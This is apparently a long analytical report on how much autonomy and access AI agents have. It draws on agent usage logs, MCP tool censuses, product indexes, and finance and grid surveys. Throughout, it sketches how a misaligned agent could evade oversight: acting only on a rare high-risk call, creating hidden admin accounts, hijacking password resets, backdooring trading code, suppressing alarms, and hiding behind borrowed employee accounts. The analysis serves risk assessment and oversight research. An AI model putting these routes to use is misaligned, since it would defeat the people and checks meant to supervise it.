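The physical limits seem more dependable, because no software update can give a robot a stronger arm. They are also the most expensive, since customers pay for strength and dexterity. Vermeer and colleagues admit that most restrictions would have an economic cost, and that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. They want governments to start now, while designs are still cheap to change. If shipments keep tripling, makers will sell about 450,000 humanoids in 2028. A new limit on strength or onboard computing will not affect the robots that people already own.

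## What usage records show about the autonomy given to agents

Today's AI agents mostly work on software rather than through robots, and the companies that run the models keep logs of what the agents do. These logs are better evidence than surveys of how much people delegate, because they can show how long an agent worked before anyone looked, and not just how many doctors, for example, use a chatbot.

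The fullest study of such logs is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (requests an agent makes to use its tools) from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. The second is sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic could follow these sessions from start to finish, but nearly all of them were software work.

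### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from a person's request until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users brought different work.

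People also supervised the agent differently as they got used to it. By default, Claude Code then asked for permission before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

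Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though they may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A misaligned agent that copied a password while doing its assigned work well would give its user none of these reasons to interrupt.

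Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic counts this as a kind of oversight, and it is useful when an agent is confused. It offers little protection against a misaligned agent, which could choose not to ask. In 12% of cases where the agent stopped, it was asking for missing credentials or other access, so a pause can also lead a person to give the agent more access.

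Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of API calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, but this drop in involvement means that people supervise agents less on some of the work where a capable agent could do the most harm.

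### Why the averages mislead

Anthropic had Claude score each API call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that the action would do no harm if it went wrong, and a 10 meant that it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent was following explicit instructions, and a high score meant that it was working independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

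Most of the results are reassuring. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve actions. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

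Exceptions included agents trading cryptocurrency, which scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, and agents retrieving patients' medical records, which scored 3.2 and 4.4. The riskiest group, at 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, wrote code that secretly sent out access keys and disguised the code as an ordinary feature. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests, and it could not tell whether the trades were real. There may therefore be fewer dangerous deployments than the scores indicate.

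These averages are useful for estimating the harm from accidents, but much less useful for estimating the harm from a misaligned AI that can choose when to act. Suppose agents make a million calls, of which 999,990 score 1 for risk and ten score 10. The average is 1.00009. A fault that strikes one call at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting one of the ten. A misaligned agent could do everything else correctly and wait for one of them. If that call gave it a foothold in a payment system, the low risk of the other calls would not reduce the harm.

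Reversibility is also a poor guide to whether an agent could gain a foothold. A grader might reasonably call creating a hidden administrator account reversible, because anyone who knows about the account can delete it in seconds. An e-mail that tells a customer the wrong delivery date is irreversible, but it gives the agent no power.

A break-in could also look harmless in these data because Anthropic could not reliably link separate API calls into sessions. An agent might read an old message, log in to a server and create an account. Each action is ordinary for an agent, and only the sequence would look suspicious.

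Rare but important uses could be missing from the data because Anthropic left out groups of calls that came from too few customers. A single grid operator using Claude to control substations, for example, would not appear. Anthropic also sampled individual calls, so a coding agent that edited files 500 times would count 500 times as much as a payments agent that made one large transfer. The share of calls in software engineering may therefore be weak evidence of the share of deployments there, or of where an agent could do the most damage.

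Claude also classified the records of its own use. When Anthropic's staff checked its judgements, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes wrongly said that one was. The 73% figure for human involvement is therefore best treated as a maximum. However, it may miss customers who review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic cannot see. There is no sign that Claude deliberately skewed the results in its own favour, but a study designed to detect misalignment would need a different classifier.

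### The gap between autonomy granted and autonomy possible

Anthropic concluded that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. METR estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. When Anthropic made the comparison, the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The gap between these figures doesn't directly measure the overhang, because the first is how long a person would take and the second is how long a model worked.

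But Anthropic warns that the two figures are not comparable. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and fits a curve to predict each model's success. The five hours therefore measure how hard the task is. If an agent took ten minutes to fix a program that would take an expert five hours, it would have completed a five-hour task. A faster model would have shorter run times without being less capable.

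METR's tests also have no users who interrupt and no real systems to damage. A 50% success rate would be far too low for unsupervised work on a company's live database, so part of any gap between the test results and actual use is ordinary caution. The estimates are rough too. Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for the later Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

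Better evidence for the overhang comes from Anthropic's finding that the longest turns grew steadily across model releases. If capability were the only limit, one would expect them to jump with each new model. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is weaker evidence because Anthropic also released better models during those months.

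Comparisons between people who use similar models in different ways are more persuasive. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) scored autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office-work products. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and office work, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Some of the difference remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models.

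OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found larger differences among users of its agent, Codex. In Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, the comparison is between OpenAI's own workers, people with accounts through other organisations, and people with individual accounts:

| June 2026 | OpenAI workers | Other organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who had used Codex recently | almost all | 17.3% | under 1% |
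| Codex's share of AI output across Codex and ChatGPT | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |

OpenAI's workers have no usage limits and learn from colleagues who know the tool well. They may also get new models early, which would exaggerate the contrast. But organisations and individuals also differ considerably from each other. Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone determined use, people with the same model would use it in similar ways. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also treats autonomy as something developers can choose for a model of any given ability.

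This supports the claim that people can give agents less control than the agents are capable of handling, at least for a while. But this gap is partly due to habit and product settings, which people can change quickly without waiting for a better model. Like slow adoption, the gap also does nothing to stop an agent from taking access it wasn't given.

### How quickly people are granting more

Much of Anthropic's first study describes the winter of 2025–26, and agents have become much more widely used since. Codex had more than five times as many weekly users in June 2026 as in January. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the number of users who are not software developers grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations between August 2025 and early June 2026. These multiples are large partly because there were few such users at the start, but they show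 that use is spreading beyond programmers.

People are also giving agents longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, agents ran for a total of about 71 hours a day, which is possible only with several working at once. Run times outside the company were much lower, but at the 99th percentile they grew by roughly 25% in organisations and 50% among individuals during the study.

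OpenAI's 71 hours is the total work of all a person's agents over a day, while Anthropic's 45 minutes is the length of one uninterrupted turn, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines which decisions people still make, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. When Claude also did most of the planning, the average was about 16.

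That division of labour leaves a misaligned agent a lot of room to act. A manager who decides that a shop's website needs a new payment page makes the main business decision, but the agent decides which files to open and which commands to run. Over the same months, the share of sessions spent deploying, configuring, monitoring or otherwise operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Some of that work presumably involves live systems. The study also excludes sessions that run without a person. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity, and they are probably the least supervised.

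Even in interactive sessions, user approval has become a weaker check on agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This may be because nearly all the requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they think harder about plans, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either bypassed approvals or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

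On 14 August, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Another AI system reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. If Anthropic repeated its first study today, the share of calls with some safeguard might well be as high as before, but the share with a person involved would probably be lower. Whether that is safer depends on how well the automated check works, including against an AI trying to get past it.

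There is a strong incentive to remove people from the process. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. A session with that much waiting would run five times as fast without it.

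Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic is an unusually keen user of agents, but its experience shows what supervision looks like once agents produce more than people can read.

People therefore have to choose what to look at. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that how closely practitioners watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. Someone who reads a random tenth of an agent's commands has a 10% chance of seeing the one that creates a hidden account. If they read only the commands that feel risky, they could read even fewer from an agent that has earned their trust with months of good work.

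## What agents can reach: tools, accounts and permissions

Even an unsupervised agent can do little harm if its action space, the set of actions its tools and permissions allow, is very small. The logs from Anthropic and OpenAI are mostly about autonomy, which is how far an agent works without a person directing or approving its steps. They contain less information about action space.

### Two separate measurements

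The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an agent that runs all day in the background and does large numbers of calculations without supervision, but whose only tool is a calculator. This agent has high autonomy and a tiny action space. Another example agent has a large action space but low autonomy, because it has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback.

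Developers can change an agent's tools without changing its autonomy, and vice versa. ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user turns on a Drive tool, gives it a browser and the Google password, or lets it run code with an access token. A setting that makes ChatGPT ask before every step would reduce its autonomy without changing its tools.

A small action space restricts a misaligned AI more than user approval does, because it works even if nobody notices anything wrong. The calculator agent can't get into a payment system, however long it runs. The agent with many tools might need its user to approve only one bad request, and users of Claude Code approve nearly all the requests they see. But some tools have no clear limits. An agent that can operate a browser, for example, can try to log in to any website.

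Limiting how many steps an agent can take on its own may also constrain it less than it seems to. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. An agent might need only three steps to find a password and use it to create a hidden account.

### A census of public tools

In a paper published in March 2026, Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied how fast the range of actions available to AI agents is growing. The paper covers tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools to any agent that supports the standard. For example, a server might offer one tool that reads a calendar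 and another that adds appointments to it.

Stein collected 73,338 possible servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. Stein then removed duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars, and entries that were not working servers with clearly described tools, which left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools analyse it, as a calculator does. Action tools change something outside the agent, by editing a file, sending an e-mail or steering a drone. Human experts who sorted samples of the tools agreed with Claude 81% of the time. Claude also separated narrow tools, which work with one service, from general-purpose ones, which can operate a browser or run any code. The experts agreed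 with this second sorting 72% of the time.

To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Workers surveyed for O\*NET rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances, and each occupation gets a score from 0 to 100. Stein treated a tool as high-stakes if it supported an occupation that scored above 75, and as low-stakes if the occupation scored below 50.

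Agents' action space grew on every measure:

| | Start of period | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Monthly downloads of servers | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools' share of use | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools' share of use | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| New servers that AI helped to write | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

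Tools that control a browser or a whole computer account for most of the shift towards action, with use measured by downloads. Some 94% of general-purpose server downloads were of servers with some ability to act. Browser and computer-control tools are also the hardest to restrict. Stein points out that a tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose and risk, whereas an agent can use a browser to download either a file it needs or malware.

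Software development and other computing work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Most of these agents don't work in settings like hospitals and power stations, but an agent that can run commands on a programmer's computer may be able to use the credentials for live systems that are often stored there.

The stakes scores have a similar problem. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, including computer systems administration. The scores are based on an O\*NET question about the effects of a worker's ordinary decisions, so they are a fair guide to how much harm a mistake might do, but not to how useful the worker's access would be to a misaligned AI. An AI looking for a foothold would probably find a systems administrator's account more useful than a surgeon's.

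Stein found few tools from established companies for high-stakes work outside finance. Some of these could manage medication, file taxes or navigate drones. Even within high-stakes occupations, the tools usually did the less important tasks. Medical tools could process images, for example, but could not authorise prescriptions. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are slow to hand over important decisions. However, an occupation's stakes explained only about 3% of the variation in how many action tools it had, so developers do not seem to be avoiding high-stakes work as a rule.

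The 62% figure for servers written with AI help is probably too low. Stein looked for traces that coding agents leave in a project's history, such as a line naming the agent as co-author, and would have missed code copied from a chatbot. When Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the documentation of 197 projects, it flagged 85. The search for traces had found only 24 of those 85, though some of the others may be projects where a person wrote the code and used AI only for the documentation.

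If agents can write their own tools, the tools that people choose for them matter less. But the tools agents write don't come with credentials. An agent could write a working program for making bank transfers and still have no account to log in to.

### Tools that can move money

Stein studied payment tools more closely, as part of a trial with UK financial authorities, and scored each server from 0 to 4 by how independently an agent could use it to pay:

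| Score | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to do with payments |
| 1 | See payment information, such as invoices or past transactions |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link, which somebody else must pay |
| 3 | Pay through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly, for example by transferring cryptocurrency |

One server that scored 4 holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet and can send money from it without outside approval. The difference between 3 and 4 matters if something goes wrong, because Stripe can refuse a suspicious payment, while a cryptocurrency transfer usually can't be reversed.

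The number of servers that could make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, when they made up about 8% of all servers. The number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools grew at about the same rate as tools overall. However, high-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the general pattern would predict.

The scale can understate what an agent could do with money. Desktop Commander, an example in Stein's instructions to Claude, is a server that lets an agent run any command on a computer. It scores 0 because it is not designed for payments, but an agent with that server and somebody's banking password could presumably pay anyone. The scale can also overstate the danger, since a server that scores 4 is harmless if its wallet is empty. Estimating what agents could steal would require knowing how much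 money they can reach, which a list of tools doesn't include.

### What downloads cannot show

A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not whether an agent ever used it. A developer who installs a server once and uses it for a year adds one download, while a company that sets up a fresh virtual computer for every job might add thousands.

Stein also had to count each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Someone who installed a browser server only to read web pages would also count as a user of its clicking and typing tools. This could make the share of action tools look larger than it is.

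Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download figures. The figures leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors in chatbots, which most people who don't program would use to connect their e-mail. Stein warns that downloads may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out. Stein also compared the downloads with Smithery's records of use, and computing tools made up about 90% of downloads but about 80% of use. The download figures therefore seem modestly biased towards programmers, at least among people who use such directories.

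The more serious gap in the data is private tools, since a company that connected an agent to its own substations or payroll would have no reason to publish the tool on GitHub. Stein treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do, and for critical systems the true figure could be far higher.

### How much freedom products give their agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by the role left to the user, and follows one request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy, through the levels:

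1. As an operator, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice while the agent plans and does the work. The user can pause the agent but may have no way to take over directly.
4. As an approver, the user mainly decides whether the agent may go ahead when it asks.
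5. As an observer, the user only watches.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied these levels to 30 prominent products available at the end of 2025. The 12 chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3, and the five browser agents at levels 4 and 5. The other 13 products let businesses build agents for routine work. Customers kept close control while designing these agents, but once running, the agents often worked at levels 3 to 5. A new e-mail or a database change could start one with nobody present.

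Browser agents therefore tend to have both high autonomy and a large action space. For example, a user of Perplexity's Comet cannot easily step in before it has finished. Business agents can be just as autonomous with a smaller action space. HubSpot's Breeze agents act mainly on a customer's own databases and tools, which limits the damage they could do elsewhere. They ask for approval by default, but those that start automatically can run without it.

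Staufer and colleagues also found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products, but none for four products whose agents run on their own. With some business products, a customer can't stop one agent without stopping all of them, which a busy company might hesitate to do on suspicion alone. Ten products showed a detailed record of what the agent had done. Four of the browser agents asked for permission only at risky steps such as logging in and paying. Asking at those steps is a sensible safeguard against a misaligned agent, which would need to log in to gain most kinds of new access.

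Developers published much less about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight items of safety information on each of 30 products and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 products, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four products had a safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. The distinction matters because a model that is safe in conversation may behave differently once it has tools and can take dozens of steps.

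The safeguards may exist despite these gaps, because the researchers relied on public documents and did not test the agents. When they asked the companies for corrections, they got substantive comments on only four products. But a customer choosing a product has little information beyond the public documents.

Nearly all of the products ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Each customer grants access to what looks like a separate agent, but a misaligned model would be running in many of these products at once. Its total access could be very large even if every customer had been careful, although its copies would have to act together, or at least alike, to use it.

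The owner of a website may not know that an agent is using it. Six of the 30 products present themselves to websites as an ordinary browser, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests so that a site can verify where they came from. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), but it has to recognise the agents first. A bank could decide against using AI and still have thousands of agents logging in to its website because its customers use them.

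### Scoring an agent by its code

One can read the program that runs an agent instead of relying on the developer's description. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose scoring an agent from its orchestration code, the software that connects the model to its tools. They score the code for impact (what the agent can affect) and oversight (how people can supervise it). They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, a framework for making agents.

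They wanted to avoid the cost and risk of running an agent to see what it does. Inspecting the code also helps if the AI might be misaligned. An AI that suspects a test can behave well until the test is over, but an inspector can still see in the code whether the program sends payments without waiting for a person's approval.

But the inspector needs the code, and 23 of the 30 products in the Index were fully closed. The code may also show only which account an agent uses to log in to a database, because the account's permissions are set in the database itself. If the agent can edit its own program, the inspection is valid only until it does.

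### Muse and Dots

Most of the agents in these studies work for programmers and businesses. Meta and OpenAI launched agents for everybody else in September 2026, Meta's Muse first and OpenAI's Dots three weeks later. Each acts through accounts the user connects and works on its own computer in the company's cloud.

The accounts these agents can use cover much of a person's life. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that Muse can connect to apps for e-mail, calendars, payments, health, shopping and the smart home. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send e-mails and make purchases. Dots also work with Slack and Microsoft Teams (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*), so they can reach people's work as well.

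More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), though some of them may never have given Muse access to anything important. Forlini gives no number for Dots. Dots probably had far fewer users at first, because it required a $100-a-month subscription until 2 December, when OpenAI opened it to people paying $20 and to users in Europe.

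Both companies have worked to limit what the agents can do. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that users choose whether Muse can only read their e-mail or also send it. Muse asks before it sends a message or buys something, and can use stored passwords without seeing them. A second agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Axios adds that users can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time.

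In November, OpenAI began offering some American subscribers a wallet for Dots (OpenAI release notes, *Примітки до релізу*, 2026). The user sees the seller, the items and the total, and approves each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent never gets the real card number.

These limits differ in how much they depend on someone making the right decision. In a finance feature that OpenAI tested earlier, ChatGPT could see balances and transactions in a person's bank accounts but had no control over the accounts, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT*. It could not have moved money even with the user's approval. The permissions for ordinary connected apps depend more on the user. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that they determine when ChatGPT may read or act, but do not change what the connected service allows. If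 the connection includes the right to delete files, a user who switches from "ask first" to automatic approval removes the main safeguard against ChatGPT deleting them.

People will want to make that switch. Meta's executives told Axios they were wary of users approving requests by reflex, so Muse carries on with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised.

Permission to read can also enable an agent to act. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through a link sent by e-mail. An agent that could read its user's mail and operate a browser might request a new password for an account it had never been given, open the link and log in. In Muse's case, Sentinel would have to distinguish this from the thousands of resets that users really ask for. If Sentinel runs on a similar model, it might share Muse's flaws.

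Stix and colleagues set the threshold for serious harm at about $1.4 billion. A misaligned model that could spend from 10 million accounts would reach that figure by spending $140 from each. But most users would have to approve the purchases, and card companies would notice millions of unusual ones and reverse many. Theft from consumers therefore looks like a poor way to gain power.

Permission to send e-mail may be more useful. An agent that writes from its user's own address can reach all of the user's friends and colleagues, who have no particular reason to doubt who is writing. This weakens Lee's view that an AI would have trouble persuading people because it would start without friends.

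### Privileges inside companies

An agent's privileges inside a company probably matter more than its ability to shop for people, but none of these sources measures them. Stein counted public tools, and Staufer and colleagues read what developers had published. Anthropic can see that an agent requested a change to a record in a customer's database, but not what else the same account would have let it change.

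Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents from 1,993 companies said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. The figure does not show what those agents were allowed to do.

Measuring an agent's privileges would require listing every account it can use and recording what each account can read, change and delete, and whether it can create accounts or give rights to others. Many companies might struggle to produce such a list even for themselves. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* gives the example of an employee whose agent has to be stopped after making changes in a ticketing system. The employee was closing other tickets by hand the same afternoon, and the system recorded both sets of changes under his name. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this problem because it sells a product to address it, but the problem is a natural result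 of letting an agent use a person's account.

Borrowed accounts would also distort any survey of AI access. Suppose a company has never created an account for an AI, but 200 of its 500 employees, including the payroll manager, have connected agents to their own accounts. The company could truthfully report that it had given AI no access to its payroll system, even though the manager's agent could change anyone's salary. If the company later suspected that agent, the payroll records might show only the manager's name beside the changes the agent had made.

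## How far AI runs infrastructure, finance and industry

Firms surveyed about AI can report only the access they know about. Sector-wide surveys are still the best evidence of how much control firms have deliberately given to AI. The most useful ones distinguish between AI that advises a person who then acts, AI that acts once a person has approved, and AI that acts without approval. Many surveys record only whether a firm "uses AI", which could mean any of the three.

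Much of the software that runs power grids and stock exchanges is narrow automation, meaning programs that each do one job, and some of it is decades old.

### Finance

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and that 105 of them answered detailed questions about agents. Firms could choose more than one answer:

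| What the firm's agents do | Share of 105 firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with some independence, but need approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

Close to half of the firms may have agents that act without approval within some limit, far more than the 2% figure implies. The categories describe how much an agent may decide, not whether a person approves each action. For example, an agent that refunds any disputed card payment under £50 acts within predefined rules, but perhaps nobody checks the refunds. Such a limit restrains a misaligned AI only if ordinary software enforces it, rather than just an instruction to the model.

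Few firms let agents handle money. No more than 9% expected to use them to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even including plans for the following year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, also thinks the use of agents in systemically important functions is limited so far, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

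This is good evidence that financial firms are slow to delegate trades and payments. They have been much quicker to delegate programming. Coding agents were among the most widely used agents in the British survey. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) drew on 628 organisations (352 financial firms, the rest AI vendors and regulators). Software engineering was the financial industry's most mature use of AI, with 42% reporting full deployment. The Centre warns that AI produces code too fast for people to review it properly by hand.

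A bank that would never let an AI agent make a trade may still let one edit the program that makes trades. A misaligned agent could use that access to add a backdoor to the trading system. The bank could still truthfully tell a regulator that it used agents for coding and not for trading.

Lending is harder to assess. In the Cambridge survey, 54% of firms reported using AI to model credit risk. That does not show whether the AI could refuse a loan or only gave a lending officer a score.

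Other surveys give much higher figures for autonomy. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with the Bank's 2%. Both figures could be right if the Alliance counted agents that act within fixed rules as autonomous. In the Cambridge survey, 52% of financial firms were adopting agents, but more than half of those were only running pilots.

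Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that 2% of AI uses in the previous British survey made decisions fully autonomously. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is a share of firms rather than uses, so the two figures do not show that autonomy stayed the same. If 100 firms had 50 AI uses each, 2% of uses would be 100 uses, which could mean one in every firm or 50 in each of two firms.

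The British figures also rely on self-reports from a small group of firms and leave out agents that belong to customers. Business Quarter reports that some institutions have begun to restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts, so at least some banks consider these agents a concern.

### Electricity and water

Power grids have long relied on machines that act without approval. Control software adjusts the output of generators every few seconds to match demand, and protective devices disconnect a damaged line before an engineer could react. Language models are new to energy systems, but these systems have used AI of some kind for decades, as Kroposki (2025) points out in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation from a US national laboratory.

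Nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries described where each kind of AI usually sits in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, in a dam or a sewage works as well as a power station. The guidance sorts an organisation's systems into levels:

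| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Controllers for one process | Small trained models that balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state |
| 2 | Software for supervising one process | Spotting early signs of a fault and alerting an operator |
| 3 | Software for supervising a whole site | Predicting maintenance and recommending actions to operators |
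| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant data |

Some models at level 1 act without approval, but they are narrow. At levels 2 and 3, AI mostly advises. Language models are typically on the business networks, furthest from the machinery, and may work on data copied out of the plant. This separation is a real barrier if data can leave the control network and nothing can come back, but it is weaker if engineers on the business network can also log in to the controllers, because an agent might use their accounts.

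These examples describe typical and possible uses, and the agencies did not count how many utilities had adopted each one.

Language models have started to reach control rooms as advisers. EPRI (2026), an American electricity research institute, offers a tool that operators can test, which answers plain-English questions about alarms and ranks the alarms by urgency. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a similar assistant that runs on a utility's own computers. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, likewise describes machine learning as a source of recommendations for its staff.

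An AI that only advises can still have a lot of influence. Suppose a storm sets off 2,000 alarms in an hour and an AI assistant picks out 20 for the operator. The operator makes every decision, but a misaligned assistant could leave out the one alarm that mattered. A second screen showing the most serious alarms, as ranked by a fixed rule, would catch some of these omissions.

Utilities use deep learning outside the control room for forecasting and for demand response (getting customers to use less power when supplies are tight), according to the trade publication Utility Dive. An NVIDIA executive told the publication that people would remain in the loop "for now". In September 2026, New York regulators who had audited utilities' use of AI warned of growing dependency on it.

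Some of that dependency may come through software suppliers. CSDET's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* describes a project at a US national laboratory on how vendors are building AI into the programs that monitor and control grids. A routine upgrade could put a language model in a utility's control room without the utility having chosen to add one.

None of these sources gives the number of control rooms that run a general-purpose model, or the number in which the model can send a command. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, from the grid software company OATI, describes a 2026 panel of practitioners on this subject, which suggests that the industry is still sharing experiences rather than counting deployments.

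### Factories, warehouses and defence

The levels in CISA's guidance also apply to factories. A camera and a small trained model can reject a badly made part with nobody watching, and software at the site level can predict when a machine will need repair. Factory robots mostly repeat movements that engineers have programmed. So factory machines do a great deal without human approval, but nearly all of it is done by machines that can do only one thing. Approval matters more for unusual decisions, such as changing what the factory makes.

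Warehouses are similar, except that software there also directs people. A picking system sends workers to shelves without needing their approval, and it can do this without any AI. Replacing it with a general-purpose agent would barely change the workers' day, but it would give the agent some control over where the goods go.

The financial surveys don't help with either setting. "Uses AI" is an especially poor measure in a factory, because it would count a camera that checks bottle caps the same as an agent that reorders the whole production schedule.

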